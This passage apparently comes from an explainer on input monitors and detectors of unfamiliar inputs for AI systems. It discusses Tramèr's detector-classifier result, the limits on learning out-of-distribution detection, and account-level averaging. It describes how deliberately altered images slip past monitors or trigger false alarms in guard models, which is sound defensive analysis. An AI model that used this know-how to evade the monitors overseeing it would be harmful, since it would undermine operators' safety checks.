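2. If it rejects the photo, search all pictures within 4 steps of the altered one for a picture that the detector accepts, and use the label of that picture.

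The search always succeeds because the original photo is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so its label must be "bleach". Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

The search is impractical because each picture has so many values. Each value has up to nine possible settings within 4 steps, so the number of pictures to search has about 3 million digits. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier withstanding changes up to e/2 can be converted into a detector withstanding changes up to e, though this too takes an impractical amount of computation. With unlimited computing time, allowing a model to reject pictures therefore at most doubles the size of the changes it can withstand.

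This gives operators a way to check whether a published result is plausible. They can estimate a detector's accuracy on altered pictures from its other error rates:

accuracy ≥ 100% − ordinary errors − false alarms − misses

One detector in Tramèr's survey had 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and up to 19% misses for changes up to a distance of 4, which implies an accuracy of at least 56%. Tramèr proved that such a result implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2 exists, but the best one he knew of reached 10%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time.

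Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers tested their detectors on a fixed set of alterations instead of ones designed to defeat the detector. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors completely. The check can't be done when developers report only an AUROC, because that number doesn't yield a useful limit on accuracy.

Tramèr argues that a robust classifier would be a breakthrough even if nobody could run it. A lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. He presents this as evidence rather than proof, so a detector that implies such a classifier may still be genuine. Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the pattern. The best guaranteed classifier scored 39% at 4 steps, and a guaranteed detector scored 37% at 8 steps.

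The proof requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure for a sticker or patch in a picture, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement. The result therefore doesn't show how hard it is to detect a misleading sticker on a bottle. It also doesn't apply to unaltered pictures, such as an ordinary photo of bleach next to ammonia.

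### When a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to learn from familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues examined when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest achievable error as it receives more familiar examples. The algorithm must do this in every situation within a defined range, without knowing what share of the traffic is unfamiliar.

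There is a proof that no algorithm can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in all possible situations. One obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose 10% of familiar photos are dark, and a new camera produces only dark photos that look just like them. The monitor can accept all dark photos and miss every photo from the new camera, or flag all dark photos and wrongly flag 10% of the familiar ones.

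| Share of traffic from the new camera | Errors if it accepts dark photos | Errors if it flags dark photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

Accepting dark photos is better than flagging them only if the new camera supplies less than about 9% of the traffic. The training photos are the same whatever that share is, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to choose. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection can be learnable despite an overlap if the algorithm knows the share in advance. An operator rarely knows it but could estimate it from a sample of labelled traffic.

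Detection can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar input could lie in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove this for models of limited capacity when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to models of any capacity, even when the algorithm can request any number of examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues reach similar conclusions for AUROC, so judging a detector by how it ranks inputs instead of how it classifies them doesn't avoid the problem.

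Detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. With enough familiar examples, the monitor can treat anything far from all of them as unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues note that, under some further conditions, the distance to the nearest stored examples is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the two groups of inputs don't overlap and the density of one changes smoothly. These results support the practical experience that a cat among brain scans is easy to detect. Fang and colleagues don't establish when detection is learnable for near cases, such as scans from a new machine, and they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

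A problem can be learnable in theory and still require an unrealistic number of examples. Covering a space with two examples along each dimension takes 4 examples for an input with two values and 1,024 for an input with ten. For the 1,024 by 1,024 image, the number of examples has about 947,000 digits. Fang and colleagues also show that a suitable neural network can learn to separate groups that don't overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images has 7.6 million digits, so the result is little help in practice.

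Real detectors nevertheless often perform reasonably well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the usual tests may have convenient properties, and that the detectors may be seeing "average-case" samples. An impossibility proof needs only one situation in which every algorithm fails, and a hospital or a voice assistant may never encounter that situation.

### Fewer dimensions, and what they leave out

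Natural photos occupy a tiny part of the 3-million-dimensional space, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and the same shapes and textures recur. Suppose photos effectively vary in 50 independent ways. The typical distance from the centre of a Gaussian would then be √50 ≈ 7 instead of 1,774. Two examples along each dimension would still require about a quadrillion examples in total, but most new photos would probably resemble some that the monitor had already processed.

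*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) gives modest support for exploiting this. It recommends reducing the number of dimensions, or comparing an image model with a simpler one, to guard against misleading densities.

This reply is much weaker against deliberate changes, because someone who alters a photo isn't limited to the 50 ways in which natural photos vary and can use the other 3 million dimensions. A monitor can look for departures from natural photos, as CIDER does by removing visual noise, but camera grain and compression also cause such departures.

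Embeddings discard much irrelevant variation, such as slight camera movement. But the encoder still computes them from the pixels, so many small aligned changes can move the embedding too. Embeddings can also lose relevant details. The image takes up about 25 million bits, while an embedding of 1,000 numbers takes up 32,000, so the average number of possible images per embedding has more than 7.5 million digits. Most of these images are random noise, but some may differ in the wording of a warning label, the number of pills in a hand or whether a bottle is open.

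Shrinking the image, or downsampling, involves a similar trade-off. At 224 by 224 pixels, the image keeps about 5% of its values, and the aligned shift in the linear example falls from 7.0 to 1.5. But a knife 40 pixels long shrinks to 9 pixels and may be hard to tell from a pen. Reducing sound from 24,000 to 8,000 measurements a second removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". An operator can limit the losses in images by also checking sections at full size, but this takes more computing and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

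### Ordinary traffic and account history

Most people who photograph their cleaning products aren't trying to fool a monitor. For them, the average error rate matters more than the worst case, and an operator can measure that average by sampling, however many dimensions the images have. But the worst case can become common. If one person finds an alteration that gets past a monitor and 10,000 others copy the picture, a sample taken the week before won't include those errors.

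Deliberate changes can also cause false alarms. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that someone with full access to a guard model can make it flag harmless images. A flag is therefore weak evidence that the sender did anything wrong, and a person should look at the image before the operator penalises anyone.

A monitor can make up for weak evidence in each request by combining several requests from the same account. In the earlier scanner example, the monitor caught only 26% of single scans from the new machine at a 5% false alarm rate. If it averages the scores of ten scans from the same source, it catches about 94% of the groups of ten at the same false alarm rate. The typicality test on house numbers also improved with larger batches, catching 42% of batches of two and every batch of ten.

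This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors within an account are often correlated. Someone who works in a dim garage may send ten dark photos that all score high for the same harmless reason. Averaging also doesn't help when normal and unusual inputs get similar scores on average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a closely related collection, even with 150 pictures per batch.

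Account history is most useful against slow or repeated misuse. It can't help with a first request, and a person who opens a new account for each request leaves the monitor with only one picture to judge.
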